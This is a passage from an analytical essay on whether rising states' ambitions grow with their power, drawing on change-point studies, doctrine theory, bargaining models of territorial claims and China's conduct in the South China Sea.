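To find sharp changes, Thies and Nieman used Bayesian change-point models, which look for dates at which a series of numbers starts to behave differently. Suppose a country has 1, 1, 1, 4, 4 and 4 disputes in six successive years. A simple model assumes that the count varies randomly around a steady average, which jumps at some unknown date. If disputes follow the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of events, and we choose the best-fitting average on each side of the break, these figures are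 about 3.7 times as probable with a break after the third year as with one after the second, and about 18 times as probable as with no break. A Bayesian version gives a probability to every possible date, so researchers can see how certain the break is and compare its timing with growth, wars and changes of government.

The data covered economic and military conflict from 1870 to the present. Nieman told Iowa State University that most of the five countries did not automatically become more prone to conflict as they grew stronger, and that domestic affairs were the main influence. The exception was Russia, which became more prone to conflict after Stalin consolidated power and has since intervened more readily in its neighbours' affairs. The two researchers also found that the countries' stated policies generally matched their actions, which suggests that a rising power's statements about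 its role are a useful guide to how it will act.

These results are a problem for anyone on either side who expects growth by itself to make states aggressive. Conflict should have risen with power if states with fixed goals simply did more as their resources grew, or if success reliably made governments want more. The findings fit better with a version of the changed-ends explanation in which events inside a country change its goals and growth is only sometimes the cause. Stalin's rise, for example, was primarily a change of leadership, though the Soviet Union was also industrializing fast.

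Bogdanov doubts how much the study tells us about revisionism. Thies and Nieman relied on other scholars' work to identify each country's role, and did not analyze official doctrines or leaders' speeches themselves. They also treated conflict as a sign that a state wanted to revise the international order. As he points out, a state can fight without wanting to change any rules, and one that does want to change them may avoid a large conflict while it still profits from the present system. His second objection helps those who argue that goals stay fixed. Richer states can often get what they want through loans, investment and market access, so their ambitions could grow, or they could gain the means to pursue ambitions they already had, without any change in the number of disputes.

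The defender can also question whether a role is an end. Nonalignment suited a poor country that wanted help from both superpowers, and India may have moved away from it because its circumstances had improved. If governments drop roles as soon as they stop being useful, roles are strategies. The role theorist needs cases in which a government kept a role that had begun to harm its interests, or turned down an advantage because it did not suit the country's idea of itself.

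### When a doctrine fails

Governments sometimes hold on to an idea after it has stopped working. In *What China Will Want*, Legro (2007) offers a theory of when they abandon foreign policy doctrines, the broad ideas that leaders use to justify their actions and establish their authority. A doctrine may call for joining the existing international order, staying out of it or overturning it. Legro argues that power and trade affect a state's intentions through its doctrine, and that doctrines change in regular ways.

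The change has two stages. In the first, the old doctrine collapses. A doctrine creates expectations, for example that keeping foreigners out will keep the country safe. If the government follows the doctrine and disaster results, critics can blame the doctrine and gain support. But if disaster comes after the government has departed from the doctrine, its defenders can say that the country should have stuck to it, and the doctrine emerges stronger. Success gives people little reason to rethink. The same defeat can therefore discredit one doctrine and strengthen another, depending on what people had expected.

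In the second stage, a new doctrine has to become established. This can fail even when people are unhappy with the old doctrine, because they may be divided among several alternatives or have none. A new doctrine is most likely to succeed when one alternative already has substantial support and its first results are good. Otherwise the country may return to the old doctrine for lack of a better one.

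Nineteenth-century Japan went through both stages. Its rulers had tightly restricted contact with foreigners for over two centuries when American warships arrived in 1853 and forced the country to open ports. Seclusion had failed to keep Japan safe. Some Japanese wanted to drive the foreigners out, but Western ships bombarded Kagoshima in 1863 and Shimonoseki in 1864, which showed that trying to expel them would go badly. After 1868 a new government set out to learn from the West. Japan was weak throughout, so growing power cannot have caused its change of doctrine.

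Legro therefore thinks that China's future aims depend on how events interact with the doctrine its leaders have adopted. He objects to the usual forecasts, that China will become more demanding as its power grows or more satisfied as its trade grows, because both just extend a current trend. Since the late 1970s, China's leaders have justified joining the world economy as the way to make the country rich and protect its sovereignty. As long as this seems to work, China could become much stronger without turning against the international order. But if foreign markets closed or growth collapsed, critics of the doctrine would have a chance to challenge it, and China's intentions could shift within a few years with little change in its power.

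On this account, the dangerous moment may come when China's growth stops, whereas a forecast based on power would put it after decades of further growth. Legro concludes that policies of containment, engagement or a mix of the two all need rethinking. Other countries can help confirm or discredit, through their actions, the promises on which China's present doctrine rests.

A defender of fixed goals can accept most of this too. The Japanese wanted their country to be safe and independent in both 1850 and 1870, but by 1870 they had learned that seclusion didn't achieve this. China's doctrine is likewise a belief about how to become rich and secure. When such a belief fails, a rational government changes its strategy and keeps its goals. Much of what Legro calls a change of intentions is a change of strategy like this, which in Mastro's terms concerns process more than outcomes.

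Some doctrines do include ends, though. For decades the Soviet Union's doctrine was that it served the worldwide victory of socialism. In the late 1980s Mikhail Gorbachev declared that interests common to all humanity came before those of any class. This was merely a new strategy for the survival of the Soviet state only if the victory of socialism had never been a goal in its own right, and many communists had sacrificed a great deal for it. If it was such a goal, the Soviet Union gave up one of its ends while its economy was stagnating.

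## How the two explanations could be told apart

Fareed Zakaria's theory of expansion in *From Wealth to Power* (1998) fits either explanation, depending on which of his sentences we treat as central. He held that states widen their influence abroad when they can, whereas defensive realists expect them to do so when they feel threatened. In his theory, a state's ability to expand depends on state power, the part of a country's resources that its government can raise and direct. After the Civil War, for example, American presidents sought more influence as the economy grew but often had to cut back their plans because the central government was too weak.

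In a passage that Rose quotes, Zakaria complains that earlier realists left it unclear whether states expand to get resources or because they already have them. He chooses the second explanation, and writes both that "increased resources give rise to greater ambitions" and that states are "influence-maximizers". The first phrase suggests that a state comes to want more as it grows, while the second suggests that it always wanted as much influence as possible and can now get more of it. His conclusion that "the more powerful they become, the more influence they seek" doesn't settle which is right, because the state in the earlier worked example also seeks more influence as it grows, even though its preferences never change.

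The blog post *From Wealth to Power reconsidered* (2011), which quotes this conclusion, points out that Zakaria does not seem to explain why states want influence. Influence might make them safer, as Mearsheimer thinks, or open foreign markets to their businesses. The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought expansion was a leftover impulse with no goal beyond expansion itself. If Mearsheimer is right, states want influence only as a means to security, and that goal stays fixed.

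Whether a country's goals have changed therefore depends on how generally we describe them. Suppose a country once wanted only to keep foreign boats out of its bay, and now wants bases on another continent. If its goal was control of the bay, that goal has changed, but if it was safe trade, it may not have. If the goal was influence over its surroundings, it hasn't changed, and nothing the country does next would count as a change.

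Frieden (1999), in *Actors and Preferences in International Relations*, describes such levels as boxes within boxes. A firm wants profits, so it seeks protection from foreign competitors. A quota, which limits the quantity of imports, would help it most, but the government would refuse one, so the firm asks for a tariff. Its preference in each box is its strategy for getting what it wants in the larger box around it. Frieden recommends choosing one box, holding preferences constant inside it, and treating any change of preferences as the start of a new interaction.

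### Fixed tastes that explain everything

Economists have had a similar dispute about consumers. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ much between people. They argued that when behaviour changes, economists should keep looking for a change in prices or incomes.

Stigler and Becker's best-known example is music. The more good music people hear, the more of it they tend to want, and Stigler and Becker explained this without a change in taste. They argued that listeners value appreciation, which they produce from time and skill. Suppose a novice needs two hours at a concert to get the enjoyment that a practised listener gets in one. Because practice lets the listener get more from each hour, they choose to listen more, even though their tastes are the same. A state could learn in the same way. After running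 one distant base, it has trained officers, charts and local contacts, so a second base costs less. The government may then take on more distant commitments because it has become better at them, even if its goals haven't changed.

They explained fashion by a constant wish for social distinction. Distinction is scarce, since one person's gain is largely another's loss. When everyone's income rises, each person has to spend more just to keep the same standing, so their spending on distinction rises more than if they alone had become richer. If rank among states works similarly, a country's naval budget could grow faster than its economy during a period of general growth, even though the country cares no more about rank than before.

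In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, an essay that borrows their title, Callahan (2001) objects that people do not talk about tastes this way. Someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year would say that their tastes had changed. An economist could reply that this person has a constant taste for novelty, which vanilla now satisfies better. Economists can always reply this way, because nobody can observe the deeper taste.

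Stigler and Becker conceded that their hypothesis can't be proved directly, and called it "trivial" because it only tells economists to apply standard economics as widely as possible. They defended it as a way to discipline theorists. Explanations based on changes of taste allow "endless degrees of freedom", whereas those based on prices and incomes have to follow rules, such as that people buy less of something when its price rises. This is a good reason to look for changes in means first, but it doesn't show that tastes never change, and a theorist who can assume any number of deeper tastes also has endless freedom.

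Zakaria's critics make the same complaint about influence. The political theorist Alan Ryan called Zakaria's theory a "near-tautology" in *A theory of growing concerns* (Times Higher Education, 1998). In *Is Anybody Still a Realist?* (1999), Legro and Moravcsik argue that assuming fixed goals explains little if those goals can range from survival to world domination. They add that Zakaria lets technology, ideology, party politics and race, among other things, affect how much a government can extract from its society, so almost any conduct would fit his theory. They find the opposite fault in Schweller, who lets states' goals vary as his cases require.

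Each side has to state the goal in advance, and narrowly enough that some conduct would contradict it. A claim that a state wants only its lost province back fails if the state goes on to take another province as an end in itself. A claim that the state wants influence is too broad for any conduct to contradict.

### What a single observation leaves open

Suppose the state in the worked example maximizes ln W + a ln(S + 40), where W is welfare at home, S is activity abroad, and a is the weight the state gives to activity abroad. Its resources, I, still equal W + S. It does best when 1/W = a/(S + 40), which gives S = (aI − 40)/(1 + a).

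With a = 1 and resources of 60, the state spends 10 abroad. If a rises to 2, it spends 26.7. It would also spend 26.7 if a stayed at 1 and its resources grew to 93.3. A foreign observer who can count the warships but not see the budget can't tell which change occurred. Later events may distinguish the two cases.

| Case | Spent abroad at first | Spent abroad later | Spent abroad at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
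| Resources rise from 60 to 93.3 and fall back; a stays at 1 | 10 | 26.7 | 10 |
| Resources stay at 60; a rises to 2 and stays there | 10 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| Resources rise from 60 to 93.3 and fall back; a rises to 2 and stays there | 10 | 48.9 | 26.7 |

The third row matches the changed-ends explanation of rising powers, because the state's priorities change while it grows. By the end, all three states have resources of 60 again, but only the first has returned to its old level of activity.

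Economists test for fixed preferences by asking whether one unchanging ranking could have produced all of an actor's choices. If prices stay the same and resources only rise, one always could have, because the state could not have afforded its later choices earlier and so never turned them down. Ties aside, spending alone can therefore prove that a state's goals have changed only if its resources stop rising or prices change. The fixed preferences may have to be odd, though. In the third row, welfare at home falls from 50 to 44.4 as the state gets richer, so fixed preferences would fit only if the country wanted less welfare as its wealth grew.

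Researchers can go further with consumers. In *Prices versus Preferences*, Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2013) developed a way to find the smallest change in tastes that would account for a set of choices, and used it to separate the effects of price and taste on tobacco consumption. But influence abroad, unlike tobacco, has no market price. The weight a is just as hard to measure. Legro and Moravcsik criticize a similar number, Joseph Grieco's k, which represents how much a state minds others gaining more than it does. They knew of no attempt to measure k except from states' behavior, which k is supposed to explain.

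Whether a colony was profitable doesn't show why a government took it. As Frieden describes the debate over nineteenth-century colonies, scholars who thought empires sought wealth listed profitable colonies, and their opponents listed unprofitable ones. But a government that wanted only wealth might take an unprofitable colony to keep a rival from closing off a market, and one that wanted only security might take a colony that happened to be profitable.

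### Wishes from before the means existed

If a state's goals are fixed, it should already have had them when it was weak. Historians can look for these goals in cabinet papers, private letters and war plans. If the goals appear only after the state has become powerful, that supports the changed-goals explanation.

An attempt that failed for lack of means, like those of the presidents Zakaria describes, is better evidence of a state's goals than a wish is. Officials can write down wishes without giving anything up, and in a large archive a determined historian can find someone who wanted almost anything. Ryan mentions in Times Higher Education that many Americans once hoped to unite the whole landmass under one government, perhaps based in Mexico City, but a hope that many citizens held is not necessarily a goal of the state.

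Cheap opportunities abroad also help show what a poor state wants, because it can afford to take them. A poor country that buys an island its neighbour is selling cheaply already wanted islands, while one that refuses the island as a gift, when holding it would cost little, probably didn't want it.

Silence is harder to interpret. Governments seldom debate goals beyond their means, so if a weak state never expressed an ambition, the question may simply never have come up. Statements of contentment are ambiguous too. Rose notes that a state can become dissatisfied simply because its share of territory, prestige and influence has not kept up with its strength, even if its interests have not really changed. A weak government that said it was satisfied may have meant that it was satisfied for a country of its size.

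Leaders also hide their aims. German leaders in the 1930s made many peace offers, and Frieden warns that a scholar who relied on them would conclude that Germany wanted peace and the status quo. Anyone who then saw Germany expand might think its goals had changed, when it had only stopped needing to hide them. Frieden thinks archives and interviews are often more accurate than public statements. But archives can mislead too, because an admiral who wants more ships has reason to tell the cabinet whatever will get them approved.

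### Retreat when power falls

If growth made a state more active through an income effect, decline should make it less active, as the neoclassical realists predict.

However, a retreat alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The third state in the table also retreats, from 48.9 to 26.7, even though its goals changed as it grew stronger. But 26.7 is still well above the 10 it spent on the way up, when it also had resources of 60. The useful comparison is between two dates when a state was about equally strong, one during its rise and one during its decline.

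Sunk commitments complicate this comparison. If a base costs 20 to build and 2 a year to run, a declining state might sensibly keep one it would no longer build. It can then remain more active than before without valuing activity abroad more. Its surroundings may also have become more dangerous, perhaps because it made enemies during its rise. If the free protection in the worked example falls from 40 to 6.7, the state will spend 26.7 abroad at resources of 60 even with a = 1. An observer who ignored the lost protection would wrongly conclude that the state's priorities had changed.

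A state's goals may also change while its power is falling. Rose summarizes research by William Wohlforth showing that Mikhail Gorbachev began his reforms after official assessments found that Soviet capabilities had greatly deteriorated. The later Soviet withdrawal from eastern Europe looks like an income effect in reverse. But Gorbachev had also introduced a new doctrine, which may have been a change of goals. Because the decline and the new doctrine came within a few years of each other, the withdrawal alone does little to show which explanation is right.

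### Power that shifts suddenly

Most of the ways growth might change a state's goals take time. Exporters have to become a majority, officers have to build careers around a base, and a government has to get used to a new role. But relative power can shift in weeks if a rival's army collapses. If the state presses an old claim the following spring, with the same ministers in office, new means are the more likely explanation. If growth changes a state's goals, its behavior should change little at first and more over the following decades.

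A slow response does not rule out fixed goals, because warships take years to build and officials may be slow to notice that the balance of power has shifted. Rose reports that Zakaria and another neoclassical realist, Thomas Christensen, both found cases in which a single event made leaders aware of changes that had been building for years. In Christensen's account, the Truman administration recognized only in 1947 how far Britain had declined. A researcher who dated that shift from economic statistics would look for the American response too early.

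A fast response doesn't rule out changed goals either, because a revolution can replace a government's goals overnight. Shocks also tend to change several things at once. A neighbour's collapse, for example, may send refugees and armed bands across the border and raise fears that another power will move in. The most useful shocks come from outside, alter the balance of power, and leave the state's government and the threats it faces much as they were. Even these are evidence only about the first few years. A state might immediately seize a province it had always wanted, and have new goals twenty years later.

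### Stopping with power to spare

A state that recovers a lost province, goes on growing and asks for nothing more seems to have had limited aims all along. Its restraint counts against both the idea that states want more as they grow and Zakaria's idea that every state seeks as much influence as it can get. According to Ryan in Times Higher Education, Zakaria acknowledges that his theory does little to explain American policy in the 1930s.

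Limited aims can also be quite specific. The historians John Gallagher and Ronald Robinson, whose work Frieden discusses, argued that Britain wanted free trade throughout the nineteenth century and took colonies only reluctantly. Britain had no need to rule a region where people would cooperate with its trade. Frieden values this argument because evidence could prove it wrong. It assumes one fixed goal and predicts that conduct will vary with local conditions.

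Ryan adds a case in which an ambition faded. For about a century, the United States was interested in acquiring most Caribbean islands. Such imperial ambitions now seem absurd, though not because the country lacked the means. Perhaps American goals changed, and the country wanted less territory as its power grew. But if Americans had wanted the islands mainly as harbours and markets, they may have stopped wanting them because longer-range ships and open trade provided the same benefits.

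The main difficulty is showing that the state had power to spare. Gilpin's reasoning implies that a state may have stopped only because expanding further would have taken too much effort or risk, and nobody can directly observe the risk of a hostile coalition. A pause may also be a trick, as Germany's peace offers were. The strongest evidence would be a long record of passing up gains that clearly would have taken little effort or risk.

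### Equally strong states that behave differently

If all states want influence and only their power limits them, states of equal power should act much alike. When they don't, their differences are evidence against a universal goal, but they don't show that any state's goals have changed, because two states may have wanted different things for centuries. Better evidence of changed goals would be two states that once behaved alike at similar levels of power and later diverged, although they remained about equally strong and faced similar threats.

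Equal strength is hard to establish, too, because governments can draw on different shares of their countries' resources. If two economies are the same size, but one government can raise 2% of output for foreign policy and the other can raise 10%, the second has five times as much to spend. It will look more ambitious even if both governments want the same things.

Comparing states by their armed forces instead of their economies creates a different problem, because military strength depends partly on what a government wants. In Legro and Moravcsik's reading of Schweller, Germany became one of the leading military powers of the 1930s because its government chose to arm beyond what its security required. On this reading, Germany's aims produced its power, and comparing it with equally well-armed states would hide much of the difference in aims.

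Comparing a country shortly before and after a change of government is one way to hold its population and industrial capacity roughly constant, since they change more slowly. Rose reports that Schweller uses Germany to illustrate the difference between a modestly revisionist power, the Weimar Republic, and a strongly revisionist one, the Nazi state that replaced it in 1933. Germany's potential power had changed far less than its government had. This supports the view that a state's goals can change, but it gives no reason to think that growth changed them.

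## Territorial claims when power shifts suddenly

When a state claims part of its neighbour's territory, it usually has to say which part. This makes territorial claims easier to study than influence or prestige, because researchers can map the claimed area and check whether it grew after the claimant became stronger. *Aims, claims, and the bargaining model of war* (Schultz and Goemans, 2019) does this for disputes between 1947 and 2000.

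Neighbouring states argue over well-defined pieces of land, though they could in principle bargain over all the land they hold. Schultz and Goemans think this is because states generally have limited aims. A state with limited aims wants a certain amount of territory and no more, either because further land would be of little use to it or because absorbing that land and governing its people would be too great a burden.

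### How much a challenger can demand

In their model, a challenger demands land and the target either hands it over or fights. The target values its whole territory at 1. The challenger would win a war with probability p, and fighting would reduce the target's payoff by c.

Suppose the challenger has unlimited aims, so it would take everything if it won. If the target fights, it keeps on average 1 − p of its territory, less the cost c. It will therefore accept any demand that leaves it with at least 1 − p − c, so the challenger can get at most p + c without a war.

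A challenger with limited aims wants only a share L and would take no more even if it won. The target can then expect to keep 1 − pL − c by fighting, so it will give up at most pL + c. The challenger therefore demands L or pL + c, whichever is smaller.

The table gives the demands of three challengers when c = 0.1.

| Chance of winning (p) | Unlimited aims | Wants 0.20 | Wants 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
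| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

As p rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the unlimited challenger's demand rises from 0.4 of its neighbour's territory to 0.7. The challenger that wants 0.05 demands 0.05 throughout. Even at p = 0.3, the neighbour would have given up as much as 0.115 to avoid a war, so this challenger was already getting everything it wanted.

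### Satisfied states and deterred states

A state that leaves its neighbour's remaining land alone may be satisfied, meaning it has what it wants, or deterred, meaning it wants more but the target would rather fight than give it up. In the model, a challenger with limited aims is satisfied when L is no larger than c/(1 − p), which is about 0.14 at p = 0.3 and 0.25 at p = 0.6. The challenger that wants 0.20 is therefore deterred at first and satisfied later.

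Satisfied and deterred states look alike while the balance of power is steady, though in Gilpin's account any state that has stopped expanding is deterred. A sudden gain in power shows which kind a state is, because only a deterred state will then ask for more.

Limited aims also affect whether a threat is believable. In earlier models, where every state wants as much land as it can get, a small demand weakens the challenger's threat, since few governments would go to war over a small piece of land. Schultz and Goemans show that a small demand need not weaken the threat when some states want only that piece, because such a state may want it badly enough to fight.

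Power can still affect whether the state presses its claim. Suppose the state's losses in a war would equal 40% of the strip's value to it. With a 30% chance of winning, it would lose on average by fighting, so its threat to fight is not credible. With a 60% chance, it would gain on average. The state may therefore stay quiet for decades and start issuing ultimatums once it has grown stronger, even though it wants the same strip as before.

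### Asking for little while weak

A small demand does not prove that a challenger's aims are limited, because a challenger with unlimited aims may have reason to hide them. Schultz and Goemans examine this in a two-period version of the model, where an unlimited challenger can mimic a limited one by asking for L while it is weak, then ask for much more once it is strong.

A simplified example shows when this works. Suppose there are two equally important periods, and both sides know that the challenger's chance of winning a war will rise from 0.3 in the first to 0.6 in the second. A war in the first period would settle who owns the land in both periods, and the target would lose 0.1 once from fighting it.

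If the target knows that the challenger is unlimited, it expects to keep only 0.3 of its territory in the second period. If it fights at once, it expects 0.7 in each period, which comes to 1.3 after subtracting 0.1 from the total. Peace is as good as fighting only if the target keeps all its territory in the first period, since 1 + 0.3 = 1.3, so a challenger known to be unlimited gets nothing in that period. An unlimited challenger that passes for a limited one gets 0.05 in the first period and 0.7 in the second.

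An unlimited challenger gains from disguising itself only if the expected shift in power is large. If its chance of winning were going to rise only to 0.5, the target would have less to fear from waiting and would give up as much as 0.1 in the first period, even if it knew the challenger was unlimited. The challenger would then do worse by asking for only 0.05.

The target will also concede only if it thinks there is at least a 62.5% chance that the challenger's aims are limited. Conceding 0.05 to a limited challenger leaves the target 0.03 better off than fighting would, while conceding it to an unlimited one leaves it 0.05 worse off. If the challenger's chance of winning were going to rise to 0.7 instead of 0.6, the required probability would be about 83%. The more steeply a state seems likely to rise, the more it gains from seeming modest, but the harder it is to convince others that its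 aims are limited.

Modest claims by a state that expects to grow are therefore weak evidence of modest aims. Its claims after it has grown are better evidence, though if it expects to grow further, it still has a reason to wait before claiming more.

### What 168 disputes show

Schultz and Goemans used geographic data on 168 territorial disputes and found that most claims were small. Few states claimed a whole country, as North and South Korea do with each other. This would be hard to explain if most states had unlimited aims, because in the model even a challenger with a 30% chance of winning would then claim two-fifths of its neighbour.

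Stronger claimants tended to make larger claims, but the relationship was weak. A weak average relationship can hide large differences between claimants. If 20 claimants in a group of 100 each enlarged their claims by 10 percentage points when their power doubled, and the other 80 left theirs unchanged, the average increase would be only 2 points. Schultz and Goemans therefore fitted a mixture model, a statistical method that assumes the cases come from several hidden groups and estimates a separate relationship for each group, along with the probability that each case belongs to it. They found one group whose claims grow with power and another whose claims do not, as the theory predicts if some challengers are unlimited and others limited.

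Comparisons between countries can still mislead, because strong and weak claimants differ in many other ways. A more direct test follows the same pair of states through a sudden change in power. Schultz and Goemans examined the 25 largest shocks to relative power in their data and found one new territorial claim by the state that had gained, and it was small.

The 25 cases count strongly against the idea that most states want more land whenever they can get it, but they are consistent with a minority that do. If one in five of the states that gained power had been deterred and ready to ask for more, the chance of seeing no more than one new claim in 25 cases would be under 3%. If only one in ten had been, the chance would be about 27%. These figures treat the 25 shocks as unrelated, but some large shocks have a common cause, so the real evidence is somewhat weaker.

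Claimants who asked for less were also more likely to get something. This fits the model, in which a target can safely make a small concession to a state that wants only a little. It also fits a simpler explanation, that governments give up small, empty areas more readily than whole provinces.

In most of these disputes, the state that gained power did not seek more, which neither side of the debate about rising powers would predict. Zakaria expects a state with fixed goals to seek more as its power grows, and others expect the same because they think success breeds ambition. The result does fit a version of the fixed-goals view in which the goals have an upper limit.

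### How China settled with Tajikistan

One of the most lopsided shifts of the period took place on China's western border, where China claimed about 28,000 square kilometres of the Soviet Union's Pamir mountains. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the land became part of Tajikistan, a new country of under six million people that soon fell into civil war. China, meanwhile, was growing fast. In the model's terms, p had jumped from a modest value to nearly 1.

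China did not enlarge its claim to Tajik territory. It settled for about 1,000 square kilometres, less than 4% of what it had asked for, and the Tajik parliament ratified the agreement in 2011. Schultz and Goemans think a state that wanted all the land it could take would have behaved very differently.

The settlement also raises a puzzle for the model. Even a limited challenger that truly wanted 28,000 square kilometres should have got them, because Tajikistan could hardly have fought. Either China wanted much less land than it claimed, or it wanted other things more. M. Taylor Fravel, whose history of China's territorial disputes Schultz and Goemans cite, favours the second explanation. He found that China had compromised in most of its disputes since 1949, usually accepting less than half of the contested land, and that it tended to do so when its government faced unrest at home. A friendly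 government in Tajikistan could help Beijing keep Uyghur separatists from operating across the border. If Fravel is right, China gave up land it wanted to some degree in exchange for security in Xinjiang, and it might have held out for more land if it had felt more secure there.

Some of China's land claims have expanded. In 2020 Chinese diplomats objected to international funding for the Sakteng wildlife sanctuary in eastern Bhutan because they said the area was disputed. Bhutan replied that the area had never come up in more than thirty years of border talks. China may be using the claim as a bargaining chip for land farther west that it has long wanted. But the claim appeared when China was far stronger than Bhutan, and a theory of fixed and limited aims did not predict it.

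### Other reasons why claims might stay small

Schultz and Goemans count a state's aims as limited even if it would like more land but finds it too expensive to govern. If each extra piece of land brings a constant benefit b, and governing the next piece costs k times the amount already taken, the state will want b/k. A richer state with better roads and more officials might halve k. It would then want twice as much land without valuing it any more than before, so a larger claim need not mean that its ends have changed. The stability of claims after large shocks suggests that this seldom happens within a few years, but a state may need longer than that to turn new wealth into a larger administration.

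The period from 1947 to 2000 was also unusual because governments had largely stopped recognizing conquests, a practice the political scientist Mark Zacher called the territorial integrity norm. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, an international coalition drove it out within seven months. A government that wanted a neighbour's land but kept quiet after seeing this was deterred, and the model would wrongly classify it as satisfied. If its leaders had instead come to think that conquest was wrong, their preferences really were limited, but by a norm that could weaken. Germany's restraint after its victory in 1871 is interesting partly because it came before any such norm.

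Russia shows what may follow if the norm weakens. It recognized Ukraine's borders in the 1990s, annexed Crimea in 2014, and declared four more Ukrainian regions Russian in 2022. All of this happened after the data end. Russia's claims grew, whether because its goals had changed or because it had earlier been too weak to pursue the goals it already had.

The end of the Cold War also complicates the test. When the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its neighbours and rivals gained relative power at once, so several of the largest shocks may be a single event. Its collapse made those states safer too. A state that had wanted a mountain pass to keep Soviet tanks out no longer needed it. If it then made no claim to the pass, that would reflect the smaller threat, and it might make one if the threat returned.

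Schultz and Goemans also left maritime disputes out of their data. The reasons a state might stop wanting land apply much less at sea. Open water has no inhabitants to govern or suppress, and new technology for fishing and drilling can make distant waters valuable. China's most contested claims are over such waters, so they provide a separate test.

### The South China Sea

China claimed the South China Sea long before it could control it. In 1947 Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government drew a dashed line around most of the sea on its maps, when its navy consisted largely of second-hand American and Japanese ships. The Communists who overthrew that government two years later kept the line, apart from two dashes near Vietnam. Two governments that had fought a civil war made almost the same claim, and neither could enforce it. This is unusually good evidence that China wanted the sea before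 it had the means to control it.

China enforced its territorial claims in stages. It took the western Paracel Islands from South Vietnam in 1974, fought Vietnam over a reef in the Spratly Islands in 1988, and gained control of Scarborough Shoal from the Philippines in 2012. Soon afterwards it began building artificial islands large enough for runways. Its navy has grown throughout this period and plans to have nine aircraft carriers by 2035, according to the Pentagon's latest report, summarized in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (2025).

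The increase is easiest to measure at Scarborough Shoal. *Occupational Risk?* (Sato, 2026) uses the position signals that ships transmit to count ship-days, one for each day a ship is present. Chinese coast guard patrols rose from 516 ship-days in 2024 to 1,099 in 2025, and reached 933 in the first half of 2026. The ships patrolled a perimeter about 30 nautical miles from the shoal, while six to eight Chinese maritime militia vessels stayed closer in. Philippine patrols also increased, from 30 to 43 ship-days a month, so China may partly have been responding to them. But the Chinese monthly average rose faster, from 90 to 156.

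China has also tried new methods at the shoal. It declared a nature reserve there in September 2025 and installed buoys and floating barriers. In May 2026 the Philippines found a platform six metres square inside the lagoon. China called it a temporary research facility, and it was gone by mid-June. As Sato notes, China has so far not dredged up land or put up a permanent building. It looks like a deterred state, since a country content with its position has no need to test how much its opponents will tolerate.

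Encounters have also become rougher. In June 2026 the Chinese and Philippine navies faced each other near Scarborough Shoal. *China and Philippines in rare naval stand-off near disputed Scarborough Shoal* (Zheng, 2026) describes this as rare because coast guards usually handle such confrontations. A month later, the crews of a Chinese speedboat and a Philippine dinghy came to blows, according to *Chinese and Philippine maritime forces clash at Second Thomas Shoal* (Dang, 2026). At the end of July, China's coast guard said it had used water cannon to drive ships away from Scarborough, according to MarineLink's *China Patrols South China Sea Shoal* (2026).

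Kang and colleagues say that China's claims "are either being resolved or remain static", even though its power has grown enormously, and that nearly all of its main concerns go back at least to the Qing dynasty in the nineteenth century. They see this as evidence against the view that a state's interests grow with its power. *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026), a set of letters in reply, includes the objection that even if Beijing's goals have not changed, its "operational tempo and risk tolerance have risen as its capabilities have grown". A commentary in Asia Times also objects that Kang and colleagues do not prove that China's aims are limited.

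These positions are closer than they sound. The new-means explanation predicts that a rising state will step up enforcement of an unchanged claim. The state's tolerance for risk may also have changed less than it seems. Gilpin's argument about costs implies that a stronger state runs less risk in pressing the same demand, so it can act more boldly without being more willing to take risks.

Some of the claim's content is new, however. The foreign ministry's statement of July 2026, which appears in China Daily's *China issues statement on certain countries' playing up of South China Sea* (2026), claims sovereignty over four island groups, and an exclusive economic zone and continental shelf based on them. An exclusive economic zone gives a coastal state the right to the fish and minerals up to 200 nautical miles from its shores. No such right existed in international law in 1947, and it became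 general only with the United Nations convention of 1982. China's claim now includes more within much the same outline, but mainly because the law began to give more to every coastal state, including weak ones.

An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2013) argues that China's claims do grow with its power. It notes that China formally put its dashed line before a United Nations body only in 2009, and that it showed little interest in the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls, until a 1968 study suggested there were large oil reserves nearby. The 2009 submission fits the example of a state pressing an old claim once its threat becomes believable, although China was also responding to claims that Malaysia and Vietnam had just filed. The Senkakus are a better example of a new interest, but China was not rising in 1968. It was in the middle of the Cultural Revolution, and what had changed was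 the islands' apparent value.

We cannot yet tell from China's behaviour in the South China Sea whether its aims there have an upper limit. China does not control everything it claims, so it resembles the challenger in the table that wants 0.20 and at first gets only 0.16. As that challenger grows more powerful, it can get more, just as a challenger with unlimited aims can. The two behave differently only after the limited challenger has reached its goal. If China came to control all the waters inside its line, we would learn more about its aims from what it did next than from what it has done so far.

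A code of conduct for the sea could give some earlier evidence, since a state with limited aims should be more willing to accept written limits. China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had meant to finish one in 2026 but will miss that date, according to ABC News' *China and ASEAN make progress on South China Sea pact* (2026). Cepeda (2026) reported in *ASEAN-China sea code still elusive despite earlier commitment to conclude by end-2026* that they have provisionally agreed on about 80% of it. The points still open include whether the code will be legally binding and which waters it will cover, and China's positions on these would reveal the most about its aims. The other claimants also disagree with one another about these points, so China is not solely responsible for the delay.

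### Whether China's list of core interests has grown

Chinese officials use the phrase "core interests" for matters on which they say they will not compromise. Additions to these interests could be evidence that rising power makes a state want more. The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) says that China's leaders have extended the term to cover Taiwan and China's claims in the South China Sea, the Senkaku Islands and the Indian state of Arunachal Pradesh.

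These claims are all older than the label "core interest", which Chinese officials began to use regularly only in the 2000s. By then China had claimed Taiwan and most of Arunachal Pradesh for about half a century, and the Senkakus for about thirty years. When officials call an old claim a core interest, they add no territory to it, but they do announce that they will no longer trade it away, which may matter. A government that would once have accepted half of a disputed area and now insists on all of it has become more demanding, even though it claims the same territory as before.

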